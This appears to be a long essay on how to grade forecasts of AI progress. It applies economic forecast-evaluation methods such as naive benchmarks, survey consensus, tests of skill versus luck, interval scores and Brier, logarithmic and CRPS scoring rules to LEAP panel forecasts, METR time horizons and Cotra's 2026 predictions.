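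James Stock and Mark Watson later found that the rule's advantage depended on the period. Phillips curves had forecast better than the rule in the 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation swung widely. From the mid-1980s inflation was steadier, so the errors of all the forecasts shrank, but the rule's shrank most. Good policy may be part of the reason. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever low unemployment threatens to push up prices, low unemployment will stop predicting inflation. In 2010, Stock and Watson still thought it very difficult to improve systematically on such simple rules.

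Surveys have done better than models. In 2007 Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei found that surveys beat every statistical method they tried for forecasting inflation a year ahead. Clements (2012), in *Characterising how surveys of US macrovariables add value*, compared the median SPF forecast with a simple statistical model from 1981 onwards. When the results are converted to ratios of RMSEs, the SPF's errors for the current quarter were between 0.63 and 0.87 times the model's for output, spending and inflation, 0.47 times for unemployment, and 0.22 times for the three-month interest rate. The SPF had more recent data, since its panelists reply in the middle of the quarter and already know the first month's unemployment and interest rates, whereas the model used data only up to the previous quarter. At the longest horizon, a year later, the ratios for unemployment and the interest rate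 were about 0.8.

Part of the panel's advantage came from noticing that average inflation had changed. A model fitted to past data will forecast a return to the old average even if that average has moved. Between 1981 and 2008 the panel lowered its year-ahead inflation forecast from about 8% to about 2%, while the model's forecast barely moved. Clements also tested the panel's short-term forecasts that departed from a smooth path back to the long-run expectation. These were generally more accurate than replacement forecasts that stayed on the path.

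Clements gave the model only what a forecaster could have known at the time. The benchmark for the third quarter of 1981 uses the data as published that quarter, and Clements re-estimated the model for each later survey. A trend compared with AI forecasts must likewise be fitted only to data available when each forecast was made.

### Choosing a naive rule for AI

A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat for inflation, but in recent years anyone who expected some progress in AI capabilities would have beaten it. For a quantity that compounds, such as a METR time horizon or a company's revenue, the natural naive forecast is that growth will continue at the same rate.

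Extrapolating a straight line through percentage scores is a poor rule for a benchmark that runs from 0% to 100%, and Todd attributes some early misses to this mistake. While scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. A logit scale reflects this and also slows the extrapolation near 100%.

The grader also has to choose, without hindsight, a period over which to measure growth. A trend fitted in December 2026 already includes whatever happened in 2026, so a forecast made that April will usually look less accurate. The grader has to compare the forecast with a trend that somebody had already estimated when the forecast was made.

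### A worked example from LEAP

LEAP, the monthly panel described earlier, is the best available source of AI forecasts for this kind of grading. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Forecasters give a median and, on many questions, a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the outcome, and they explain their reasoning in writing.

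The panel's spring 2026 question about the year's longest 80% METR time horizon makes a good test. The organisers gave 1.5 hours as the starting figure on April 20. The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours, which is log₂(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings higher. Over the 8.4 months left in the year, that implies one doubling about every seven months.

Here is what trends that people had already published would have given from the same starting point:

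| Forecast | Published | Doubling time | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | | 1.5 hours |
| Median expert | April to May 2026 | 7.1 months (implied) | 3.4 hours |
| METR, since 2019 | January 2026 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Greenblatt, 2025 only | August 2025 | 135 days | 5.6 hours |
| METR, since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, faster of two | April 2026 | 4 months | 6.4 hours |
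| *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* | Early 2026 | 3.6 months | 7.5 hours |

These doubling times describe the 50% time horizon, but METR says that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same as the fastest row. The grader still can't use the November estimate, or treat its match with the fastest row as a reason to choose that row.

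The experts' median is close to METR's trend since 2019, so they may simply have extended it. Three months before the survey, METR had published its faster trend since 2023, and Greenblatt had found a similar speed-up the previous summer. I would compare the experts with the trend since 2023, because it came from the organisation that measures the outcome and drew on recent models. But the trend since 2019 was also public, and a grader who chose it would find that the experts had done about as well as the trend.

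*U* depends heavily on which simple rule the experts are compared with. Suppose the year ends at 5 hours. Measured in doublings, the median expert's error would be −0.56, the error of METR's faster trend +0.21 and the error of the no-change rule −1.74. With a single question, *U* is the size of the experts' error divided by the size of the rule's. The experts would score 0.32 against no change, which looks excellent, but 2.6 against the faster trend, which looks terrible. The median expert and the faster trend would be equally accurate if the year ended at 4.4 hours, the geometric mean of their forecasts of 3.4 and 5.8 hours. Above that, the trend would be more accurate.

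The record will probably pass 4.4 hours by the end of August. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for the Claude Mythos preview three days before the survey closed, and the record would get there from that figure even at the old pace of doubling every seven months. A month after the preview, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of the preview, including on some tasks that no public model had solved.

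METR has been slow to add 80% figures, though. Its running list had no entry later than the preview's in August, and lacked results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is a 50% figure on new tasks, and converting it to an 80% figure depends on how steeply a model's success falls as tasks get longer. In spring the record 50% figure was about 12 hours and the record 80% figure was 1.5 hours, a ratio of 8. At that ratio, 27 hours becomes 3.4 hours at 80%, which is the experts' median, while at a ratio of 4 it becomes 6.8 hours, which is above the faster METR trend.

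Even the 3.1 hours is uncertain. METR (2026) reported in March that a model's failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and lower the 80% figure, and that reasonable alternative fits would as much as double it for recent models. A doubling is about the size of the gap between the experts and the four-month trend. Whoever scores this question will need to use METR's published method, even if another fit is better.

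The starting figure also raises a fairness problem. Panelists who answered in April started from 1.5 hours, while those who answered on the last weekend could have known about the 3.1-hour figure. A grader who knows the date of each answer could compare it with a trend that starts from the latest figure available then. Without the dates, the trend from 1.5 hours is the fairer comparison, because the organisers supplied that figure.

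### Why the average beats most forecasters

The Diebold-Mariano test can also compare a forecaster with the consensus. Most forecasters do worse than the consensus. In 1984 Victor Zarnowitz found that the average forecast in American surveys was more accurate over time than most of the individual forecasters.

The reason is partly arithmetic. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts around their average.

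If three economists forecast growth of 1%, 2% and 4.5% and growth turns out to be 2.5%, their squared errors are 2.25, 0.25 and 4, which average 2.17. The consensus, calculated as the mean of the three forecasts, is 2.5%, and its error is zero because the overestimate cancels the two underestimates. The squared error of the mean can't be larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, but one wildly wrong forecast can make the mean less accurate than most of them, and using the median protects against that.

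Averaging forecasts helps less when forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If all forecasters have the same RMSE and any two forecasters' errors have correlation *ρ*, the RMSE of an average of *n* forecasts is √[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*] times a single forecaster's RMSE.

| Forecasts averaged | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
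| 50 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of fifty forecasts is barely more accurate than a single forecast. American economists were in roughly this position during the long period when their interest-rate forecasts were too high, and adding more forecasters would not have helped.

Some LEAP forecasts look similar. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of experts had a median of 90% or more. The best score reached 94% in September 2026, so more than three-quarters of the panel underestimated the 2030 score. When every forecast is too low, averaging cancels no errors, and the absolute error of the average forecast equals the average of the individual absolute errors. The public's median was 50%, so the experts still did better than the public.

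LEAP's record looks better on one question. Its experts gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, the consensus did better than the quarter of experts who gave less than 30% and worse than the quarter who gave more than 81%. But this is only one event, and probability forecasts need a different kind of score from the errors discussed here.

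A survey can also introduce an error that the whole panel shares. One question asked what share of American working hours would involve generative AI by 2030. The organisers showed panelists a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. The later version implied about 4.1%. The median answer, 18%, is nine times the first figure but about four times the second. Panelists who reached their answers by multiplying the starting figure will all have started too low, and averaging their answers doesn't correct that.

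Murphy and colleagues estimate that about 51% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging can take advantage of disagreement, and there is enough of it here for the consensus to beat many panel members. The example above suggests that the consensus may still not beat a simple trend.

A plain average of forecasts usually does as well as or better than one that gives more weight to people with good records. In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for combining two forecasts, and in principle such weights could beat a plain average. But the weights have to be estimated, and estimates from a short record are noisy. Only a handful of AI outcomes are available, so anyone who reweights the panel is mostly rewarding whoever was lucky on those questions.

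### Telling skill from luck

If some forecasters were reliably better than others, it would make sense to listen to them instead of the consensus. In 1987, Herman Stekler looked for such forecasters in the Blue Chip survey. He ranked the participants by accuracy in each year from 1977 to 1982 and concluded that some were significantly better than others. Roy Batchelor replied in *All Forecasters Are Equal* (1990) that Stekler had applied the rank test incorrectly. The corrected test showed no significant differences.

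Luck can produce impressive records. If 100 equally good forecasters each have an even chance of beating the median in any year, about three of them will beat it five years in a row.

Antonello D'Agostino, Kieran McQuinn and Karl Whelan built a test around this problem in 2012, using the SPF. Some panelists answer only in easy quarters, so the test first has to make their records comparable:

1. Divide each forecaster's squared error by the average squared error of everyone who answered that quarter.
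2. Average these relative errors for each forecaster over all the quarters they answered.
3. In every quarter, shuffle the forecasts at random among the people who answered, and calculate the averages again. Shuffling removes any lasting skill but keeps the quarters, the forecasts and each person's pattern of attendance.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and compare the real best, middle and worst records with the shuffled ones.

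The best real forecasters were about as good as the best shuffled ones, so luck could explain most of their success. But a small group was persistently worse than luck would explain, so a grader might reasonably drop bad forecasters without knowing which of the others to prefer.

Superforecasters are evidence that forecasting skill can last. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament on world events, and later research found that they stayed accurate over several years. But their skill doesn't seem to carry over easily to AI. In Todd's review, they and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Murphy and colleagues also compared members of the public who had been accurate in other studies with those who had been inaccurate, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other.

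The shuffling test would work on LEAP, which surveys the same people repeatedly. But it needs enough settled questions to tell people's records apart, and AI results tend to be correlated. Someone who expected fast progress in 2026 would have scored well on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and revenue, which is closer to being right once than three times. Shuffling each question separately would count those as three independent successes, so the grader should shuffle people's answers to related questions as a block.

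### Bold forecasts and safe ones

Forecasters don't always publish what they believe. Some want attention and others want to avoid standing out.

In 1999 David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum modeled a world in which the forecaster who comes closest in a given year gets most of the publicity. Suppose growth is most likely to be 2.5%, with a standard deviation of one point, and 19 forecasters predict 2.5%. A twentieth who predicts 3.5% wins whenever growth is above 3%, which happens 31% of the time. Predicting 2.5% like the others would give that forecaster a 5% chance. The bold forecast doubles the expected squared error but makes winning about six times as likely. The model explains how individual forecasts can be extreme while the consensus stays accurate, because the bold forecasters spread out on both sides. In the Blue Chip survey, Laster, Bennett and Geoum found that forecasters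 in the industries with most to gain from publicity, such as independent forecasting firms, strayed furthest from the consensus.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen analysed the same contest in 2006 and also found that forecasters exaggerate their differences. When clients take forecasts at face value and forecasters instead want to seem well informed to them, they move their predictions towards what everyone already expected. This is a form of *herding*, which means staying close to the crowd for safety.

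The evidence is mixed on which forecasters stay close to the consensus and which depart from it. Owen Lamont found in 1995 that forecasters in the *Business Week* survey became more radical as they gained experience. *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting* notes that Tom Stark could not reproduce the result in the SPF. The SPF is anonymous, so its members have less to gain from being noticed. Batchelor found in 2007 that some forecasters were persistently optimistic or pessimistic in ways that existing theories of strategic bias did not explain.

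In 2006, Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati developed a simple test of whether stock analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus or hold back. If forecasters are honest and unbiased, then among forecasts that were above the consensus at the time, about half the outcomes should be above the forecast and half below. If most outcomes are below, the forecasters exaggerated, and if most are above, they held back. For forecasts below the consensus, the interpretation is reversed. A shock that pushes all the outcomes in one direction will distort each half of the test, so a grader has to combine both halves. The 2006 study found that stock analysts exaggerated.

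### The record of AI company leaders

The leaders of AI companies speak under their own names, and predicting rapid progress may help them raise money, recruit staff and get attention. This suggests that their forecasts are likely to be too bold. But they also know more than most people about what is coming, so the bias may be smaller than their incentives imply.

Todd's review gives the best available estimate of their record and found them slightly too optimistic. A good rule of thumb was that whatever they forecast for six months ahead would take six to 18 months, so progress ran at between a third and all of the speed they forecast. Many of LEAP's forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, and by more. AI systems reached the panel's median FrontierMath score for 2030 within about a year, at least four times as fast as forecast. That is one of the panel's worst misses, so it exaggerates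 the contrast.

The company leaders' forecasts are also much harder to grade, because they rarely come with rules for settling them. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he said this was true within Anthropic. His forecast was right or about a month late if it was about Anthropic's own code, but clearly wrong if it was about all the code in the world. Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast is coming due now, and nobody agreed beforehand on how to settle it.

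A leader can also influence the outcome being forecast. When a chief executive forecasts how much code the company's AI will write, the forecast is partly a plan, and staff may work towards it. A correct forecast of this kind is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast about a competitor.

People also tend to remember the bold predictions that came true. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy". Schmidt made a good call, but so many prominent people made bold predictions about AI that year that some were bound to be right.

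A fair test would start from a complete list of each leader's dated predictions, including the forgotten ones, and apply the analysts' test to those that predicted faster progress than the consensus at the time. Todd's summary suggests that outcomes would usually fall short of them. Company leaders rarely forecast slower progress than the consensus, so the grader could run only half of the test and could not easily tell exaggeration from a shock that slowed everyone down. But the shocks of the past two years have mostly sped progress up, so exaggeration is the likelier explanation.

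### What insiders know

The closest economic parallel to an AI company's private knowledge is the Federal Reserve, whose staff forecasts stay secret for five years. In 2000 Christina Romer and David Romer asked whether a person who had both the staff's forecast and a private one should pay any attention to the private one. They regressed the outcome on both:

*A*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁ × Fed forecast + *b*₂ × private forecast + *u*ₜ

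If the private forecast adds nothing, *b*₂ should be zero. Romer and Romer found that for inflation the best weight on the Fed's forecast was close to one and the best weight on the private forecast was close to zero, so someone who had both would do best to ignore the private one. They suspected that the Fed's edge came mainly from the large resources it puts into forecasting.

D'Agostino and Whelan found in 2008 that after 1991 the Fed no longer beat private forecasters, except on inflation at very short horizons. Both did much worse than before relative to naive rules, as Atkeson and Ohanian's results would suggest. Edward Gamber and Julie Smith also found that the gap in inflation forecasts had narrowed, especially after 1994, when the Fed began to announce its interest-rate decisions. Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright found that much of the Fed's remaining edge came from its knowledge of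 current conditions. When they gave simple models the Fed's estimate of the current quarter, the models could compete with the Fed on output growth, though not on inflation.

AI companies should have a similar advantage in predicting the next few months' benchmark scores, because they test models for weeks or months before anyone else sees them. The LEAP question on METR time horizons shows how large this advantage can be. Todd dates the 3-hour result to April, but METR did not publish it until May 8. Anyone who had seen the preview model's results before then would have known that the panel's forecasts for December were nearly out of date.

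An insider's advantage should shrink for forecasts further ahead, because a company doesn't know how well a model will work before training it. The LEAP panel allows a rough test of this. If industry experts had valuable private information about the years to 2030, their forecasts should differ from those of academics and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups, few of them statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because not everyone who works in industry works at a leading AI company, and those who do may be careful not to reveal what they know.

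METR's June test of Mythos 5 gives some idea of what inside information adds. The test could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because the model did too well on the hardest tasks, but METR judged from its own results that the model was roughly on trend. Anthropic then shared a small amount of extra evidence, which supported the same conclusion that an outsider could have worked out from the trend.

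METR's October assessment went deeper, estimating that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. (RSI is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The estimate supports the company leaders' credibility, but not independently, since much of the evidence came from Anthropic. METR negotiated the right to disclose when Anthropic had removed something important. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

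Nobody can yet run Romer and Romer's regression on AI companies, because it requires dated forecasts from insiders and outsiders on the same questions, with enough outcomes to estimate two weights. The Fed's practice suggests a way to collect them. Before each LEAP survey, a company could give its staff's forecasts to an outside body such as METR, which would release them after a year or two, when the information no longer helps competitors. Staff would have no reason to exaggerate for publicity, and outsiders could eventually measure how much weight an insider's forecast deserves.

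## Scoring probabilities, ranges and dates

A forecast error shows how far a forecaster missed, but not how sure they were. Someone who predicts growth of 2%, give or take half a point, makes a much more precise claim than someone who predicts 2%, give or take three points. If growth turns out to be 4%, both have the same error, but the confident forecaster deserves a worse grade. Economists have several ways of grading confidence, and most of them work for AI forecasts too.

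### Are the ranges wide enough?

The simplest check on a forecaster's ranges is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. If a forecaster gives each range a 50% chance of containing the outcome, about half of the outcomes should fall inside. LEAP's panelists give 50% ranges on many questions, so a grader can check their coverage once enough of those questions resolve.

Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster could get perfect coverage on 50% ranges by making every second range too wide to miss and the others too narrow to hit. The *interval score* prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − *α*, with equal chances of missing on either side,

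interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, if it falls outside).

A lower score is better. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the year's longest 50% METR time horizon had a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40, so *α* is 0.4 and the penalty for an outcome outside the range is five times its distance from the range. The range is 1.4 doublings wide, so the 27 hours that METR reported in November, which is inside it, would score 1.4. An outcome of 100 hours would score 8.0. In a later post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that METR could find enough hard tasks to measure it.

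A grader can check the whole of a forecaster's distribution with the *probability integral transform*. Despite its name, this is just the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome landed. If *F*(*x*) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be *x* or less, and the outcome is *y*, then

*z* = *F*(*y*).

If the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and growth is 3%, then *z*, the probability the forecast gave to growth of 3% or less, is 0.84. If a forecaster's distributions are right, *z* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The grader calculates *z* for every forecast and draws a histogram. If the values cluster at both ends, the distributions were too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the distributions were too wide. A cluster at one end suggests bias.

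Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery pointed out a weakness in the test in 2007. A forecaster who always gives the long-run distribution of growth can produce a flat histogram without saying anything useful. They proposed preferring the *sharpest* of the forecasters who pass, meaning the one with the most concentrated distributions. Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts*, replied that their example had unrealistic features for economic time series and so did not show that the existing tests were inadequate. Growth tends to stay high or low for a while, for instance, so the values of *z* from someone who ignores current conditions would come in runs. A test for independence could detect these runs even if the histogram were flat.

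### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published ranges for its forecasts since the 1990s in *fan charts*, which show bands of probability that widen further into the future. It built the fans from the errors in its forecasts since 2004, giving less weight to errors from 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then widen or narrow the fan to reflect its view of current uncertainty, and skew it upwards or downwards to reflect the balance of risks.

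Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended dropping the charts. In his report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he considered past errors a defensible starting point but found that the committee's adjustments had little or no basis in data, which gave the charts a false precision. The committee also adjusted each chart without working out the effect on the others, although a greater risk of high inflation should affect the forecasts of growth and unemployment. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty. He suggested that the Bank instead publish its record of past errors, an analysis of recent misses and some alternative scenarios.

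The Bank only partly followed this advice at first. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, October 2025) said that the Bank would keep the charts "for now", but would base them on past errors without the committee's adjustments and describe the balance of risks in words. This makes the charts easier to grade, because the committee's judgement about skew can no longer cause a failure of coverage.

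In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Two months later Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, defended the fan chart in *Central reservations* (2026). He blamed its poor reputation on badly specified inputs and on mixing past errors with ad hoc judgements, and pointed out that scenarios can't provide a probability distribution. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, thought that scenarios encouraged members to focus on their own views at the expense of a collective one (Cyprus Mail, *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy*, 2026). Taylor's objection matters more for grading, because three paths without probabilities can't be scored, and with enough paths, one will usually turn out to be roughly right.

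Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the Bank's inflation fans relatively well calibrated and its GDP fans less so. Their own statistically estimated ranges did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. Millard (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that the fans of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a British forecaster, described the institute's past errors imperfectly. Millard still recommends fans based on past errors, with widths that follow survey measures of uncertainty, but sees no convincing way to decide how far to skew them.

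Outliers such as the 2020 errors can make a fan far too wide for ordinary years. *Censored Density Forecasts* counts how often outliers occur but ignores their size. This method gave more stable estimates for Federal Reserve and Bank of England errors, and outperformed the Bank's official forecasts of risk after the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

### How overconfident are professional forecasters?

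The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks panelists to divide 100% among a set of ranges, such as growth of 1% to 2% or 2% to 3%. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore examined 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% sure, they were right about two-thirds of the time. The economists were experienced and received regular feedback.

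Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), by Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed, finds that overconfidence depends on the forecast horizon. Del Negro took the panel's distributions for output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022 and divided each squared forecast error by the variance of the forecaster's distribution. This ratio should average 1 if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. It was between 2 and 4 at horizons of one to two years, which indicates overconfidence, but below 1 at less than a year, so the panelists were slightly better at short-term forecasting than they thought.

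Because the ratio compares variances, a ratio of four means that the ranges were half as wide as they should have been. With unbiased, normally distributed forecasts, the effect on coverage would be:

| Average squared error / implied variance | Outcomes inside 90% ranges | Outcomes inside 50% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 37% |
| 4 | 59% | 26% |

The evidence is weaker for inflation than for output. The 90% intervals for the inflation ratios include 1 at every horizon, while the output ratios are clearly above 1 only for horizons longer than six quarters. The results also depend on how the grader turns a panelist's ranges into a smooth distribution. Del Negro and two coauthors used a flexible method and found that fitting a standard beta distribution instead changed the results a lot at long horizons.

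Experimental psychologists find the same fault in other fields. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. They think people know the centre of their distribution may be wrong but don't know how to widen the distribution to allow for this. If they are right, AI forecasters are especially at risk. Someone who extrapolates METR time horizons can easily express the scatter around the trend, but in long-range forecasts the larger uncertainty is about the growth rate.

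### Scoring rules

A *proper scoring rule* grades probability forecasts with a single number that combines calibration and sharpness. Forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting the probabilities they believe.

For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the forecast probability of "yes" and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is

(*p* − *o*)²,

so 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. (Some writers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

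*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The absolute error |*p* − *o*| looks like a reasonable alternative but isn't proper. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% would expect an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%, so the score rewards exaggeration.

The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, and higher scores are better. Someone who gave 50% scores −0.69, and someone who gave 1% scores −4.6. Anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they forecast later.

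For numerical forecasts, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) applies the Brier score to every possible threshold and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − 1(*x* ≥ *y*)]² d*x*,

where 1(*x* ≥ *y*) is 1 if *x* is at or above the outcome *y* and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. For a forecast that gives a single number with complete certainty, the CRPS is the absolute error, so it can compare people who give ranges with people who don't. It has the same units as the outcome. A grader of METR time horizons should therefore take logarithms first, or a few very long time horizons will dominate the average.

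Suppose four forecasters all expect growth of 2%, and growth turns out to be 3%:

| Standard deviation of the forecast | 90% range | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (certain) | 2% only | 1.00 | −∞ |
| 0.25 points | 1.6% to 2.4% | 0.86 | −7.5 |
| 1 point | 0.4% to 3.6% | 0.60 | −1.4 |
| 2 points | −1.3% to 5.3% | 0.66 | −1.7 |

Both rules give a better score to the forecaster with a standard deviation of one point, but the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence far more than the CRPS does. The logarithmic score suits questions where confident error is dangerous. The CRPS is safer when a forecaster's careless assignment of zero probability shouldn't decide the ranking.

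Epoch AI reported median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65% for the AI Digest survey's three resolved questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, and every answer was "yes". The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.1225. Their mean is 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The mean logarithmic score is also slightly worse, at −0.715 against −0.693. The 30% forecast, which contributed most to the poor scores, was for the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where many forecasters doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help.

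The ranking would have changed if the organisers had resolved the voided persuasion question, which had a median forecast of 40%, as "no". The mean Brier score would then have been 0.233, which is better than the score from always forecasting 50%. The three "yes" answers also aren't strong evidence that the medians were wrong. If the questions were independent and the medians exactly right, there was a 12% chance that all three events would happen.

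### Why a hit rate is no substitute

Many AI predictions come without probabilities. The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. The 69 graded predictions from the 2018 to 2025 reports include 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

Publishing every verdict with a reason is better than most commentators manage, but a hit rate doesn't show whether the forecasters were any good. The same hit rate can go with very different Brier scores, depending on the probabilities the forecasters gave. With partial hits counted as misses, their score would be 0.35, which is poor, if they had given every prediction an 80% chance of coming true. It would be 0.25 if they had given every prediction 48%, and 0.01 if they had given 90% to the 33 that came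 true and 10% to the rest.

Hit rates also reward safe predictions. The report acknowledges that "Predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing", and says that most of its own predictions are of unlikely events. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if informed outsiders had given those events a 20% chance, but a grader would need to know what outsiders thought at the time. The report invites readers to vote on its nine open predictions for 2027. Collecting those votes as probabilities and publishing them before the outcomes would provide the benchmark that its earlier predictions lack.

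Partial hits leave graders a lot of discretion. The authors graded their own ten predictions from the 2025 report as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The hit rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses, 45% if they get half credit, and 70% if they count as hits. The authors advise readers to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion".

The State of AI Report attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 report marked this as a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. With a one-year deadline, a prediction that was three years early gets the same score as one that was completely wrong. Forecasting probabilities for several dates would let graders distinguish the two.

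### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, attached probabilities to ten qualitative forecasts in January 2026. In each of five areas Cotra chose an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. On August 13 Cotra reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from the AI models Fable and Sol:

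| Area | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Very close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
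| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an outstanding text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The review calls a prediction "falsified" when AI has done the task. But Cotra expected AI to do the tasks she gave an 80% chance, so the Pokémon result counts in the forecast's favour.

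Each forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 if the likelier outcome happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the less likely outcome happens in *n* of the ten, the mean score is 0.04 + 0.06*n*. A calibrated forecaster should expect two surprises and a score of 0.16. Three surprises would give 0.22, and four would give 0.28, which is worse than always saying 50%.

On a strict reading of the August statuses, the party, the film and the visual novel were not yet done, and the mathematics paper was. If nothing changed by December 31, there would be four surprises and the score would be 0.28. If the unclear cases were read the other way and the film was finished by the end of the year, as Cotra expected, there would be no surprises and the score would be 0.04. Any 20% task that AI completes late in the year would raise either score.

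The disputes are mostly about what counts as fulfilling a prediction. When asked about the party, Fable answered that an AI had probably organised one without anyone documenting it, while Sol answered that this probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer and left the status unclear. For the visual novel, Cotra suspected that people had done more work on the existing games than the one-paragraph prompt allowed. In mathematics, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper. Cotra considered the prediction beaten "in spirit" because it was mainly about the mathematics. A question that asked for an accepted paper would have been clearer, though journals can take longer than a year to decide.

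Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. The Brier score can't show this, because it is the same whether AI did a task in January or December. Some of the speed may come from how Cotra chose the tasks, which had to be easy to specify and were therefore easier for AI.

### When the date hasn't arrived

Forecasts of AGI and similar milestones are usually probability distributions over dates. Every month without the event is evidence about the forecast, so graders can start scoring it before the event happens, though they often assume they can't.

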